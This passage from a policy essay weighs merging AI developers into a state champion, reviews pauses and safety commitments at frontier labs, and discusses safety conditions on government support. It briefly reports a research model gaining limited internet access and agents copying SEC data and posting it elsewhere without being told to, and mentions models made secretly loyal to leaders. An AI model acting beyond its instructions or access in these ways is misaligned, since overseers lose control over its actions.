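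Merging projects could also make model weights harder to steal, because there would be fewer systems to break into and probably more government protection. If four developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 34 percent. But a single project would be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks sooner. The government could also help all four companies protect themselves without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more to protect weights from ordinary thieves than from China, which has the resources and a strong motive to keep trying.

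Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a lone project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no domestic competitor with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best models to the public, and its leaders could more easily make those models secretly loyal to themselves. In the worst case, a small group could use the models to seize control of the government. Supporters can answer that the project could have strict legal limits, and that many private companies could adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because a government can repeal a rule more easily than it can recreate a competitor.

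They conclude that the effect is very unclear but guess that one project would be worse. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and acknowledge that a higher estimate could reverse their conclusion. The disagreement probably depends mostly on which risk people fear more, since the risk of losing control of AI is a reason to want fewer developers and the risk of a coup is a reason to want several.

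A milder policy is to subsidize a champion while its rivals stay in business. The rivals can check the champion's work, but they also keep the race going. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes an American-led project in which other countries would have a say in a small number of decisions. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. The series argues that this would carry much less catastrophic risk than a project run by the United States alone.

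### What leading developers have done

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, its second halt in three months. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company traced the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. Condon reported the pause hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case, agents copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to.

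The 11-day pause is evidence that a frontier developer will stop when something goes wrong, but only weak evidence that a lead is what allows it to stop. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points, much less than the uncertainty in any single model's score. A company hardly needs state support to pause for that long.

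OpenAI wasn't clearly the leader either. Anthropic had the highest published score at the start of September, and The Next Web had reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. OpenAI may have had a stronger unreleased model, but the incidents explain its pause better than its competitive position does. Its new safety rules don't depend on whether it is ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that staff must stop the training run or evaluation if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

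Anthropic moved in the opposite direction earlier in the year. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments, in place since 2023, to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Anthropic trailed OpenAI by about three months in April, so this fits the idea that a developer that is behind takes fewer precautions. But Anthropic does not seem to have changed its policy after taking the lead. In November, a public statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, still criticized the decision.

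Anthropic changed its promise to pause, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have paused under the old policy. A company can also drop such a promise while spending more on safety research. There are only two cases, the companies' motives were mixed, and neither company had a large lead that a government had paid for, so the cases can't show what a state-backed champion would do. A better test would track the share of computing power that each developer devotes to safety as its lead grows and shrinks, but developers don't publish that figure consistently.

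Several industry leaders have asked for a slowdown that includes everyone. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for "pacing the frontier" and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also said he hoped the industry would slow down. OpenAI has promised to press for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

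These appeals suggest that even the leading companies don't think they are far enough ahead to slow down alone. The appeals may also serve the companies' interests, since a common rule would keep each of them from losing ground. In Gan's calculation, if one of three developers almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. The 75 percent starting point is an assumption Gan took from a published scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the risk levels themselves.

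### Safety conditions on support

A government can make its support for a champion conditional on safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheaper computing power in return for a commitment to a certain level of safety. Even modest sums could be useful. If cheap financing in Ohio saved OpenAI $333 million a year, that money could pay for monitoring on about $1.7 billion of computing, or 3 percent of what the company expected to spend in 2026, assuming monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of computing.

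Governments have done little to make their support depend on safety. The land, permits and power plants in Ohio come with no publicly known safety conditions on OpenAI's models. South Korea's contest tested safety, but only as part of a category worth 15 of 100 points. The Pentagon did the opposite when it expelled Anthropic for restricting how its models could be used.

The closest thing the United States has to a general AI safety requirement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. A company that ignored it would not automatically lose a contract or a site.

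Conditions on safety spending alone would reduce risk less than one might expect. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, developers respond by also putting more into capability research, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common limit on research, it falls to 4 percent.

A condition also has to be enforceable. Officials would need to inspect training runs and be willing to withdraw support, even from a sole supplier or a company in which a public fund owns shares. A contract that releases computing power every few months, after an independent check, would make the threat of withdrawal more credible than a 20-year lease or a single large grant would.
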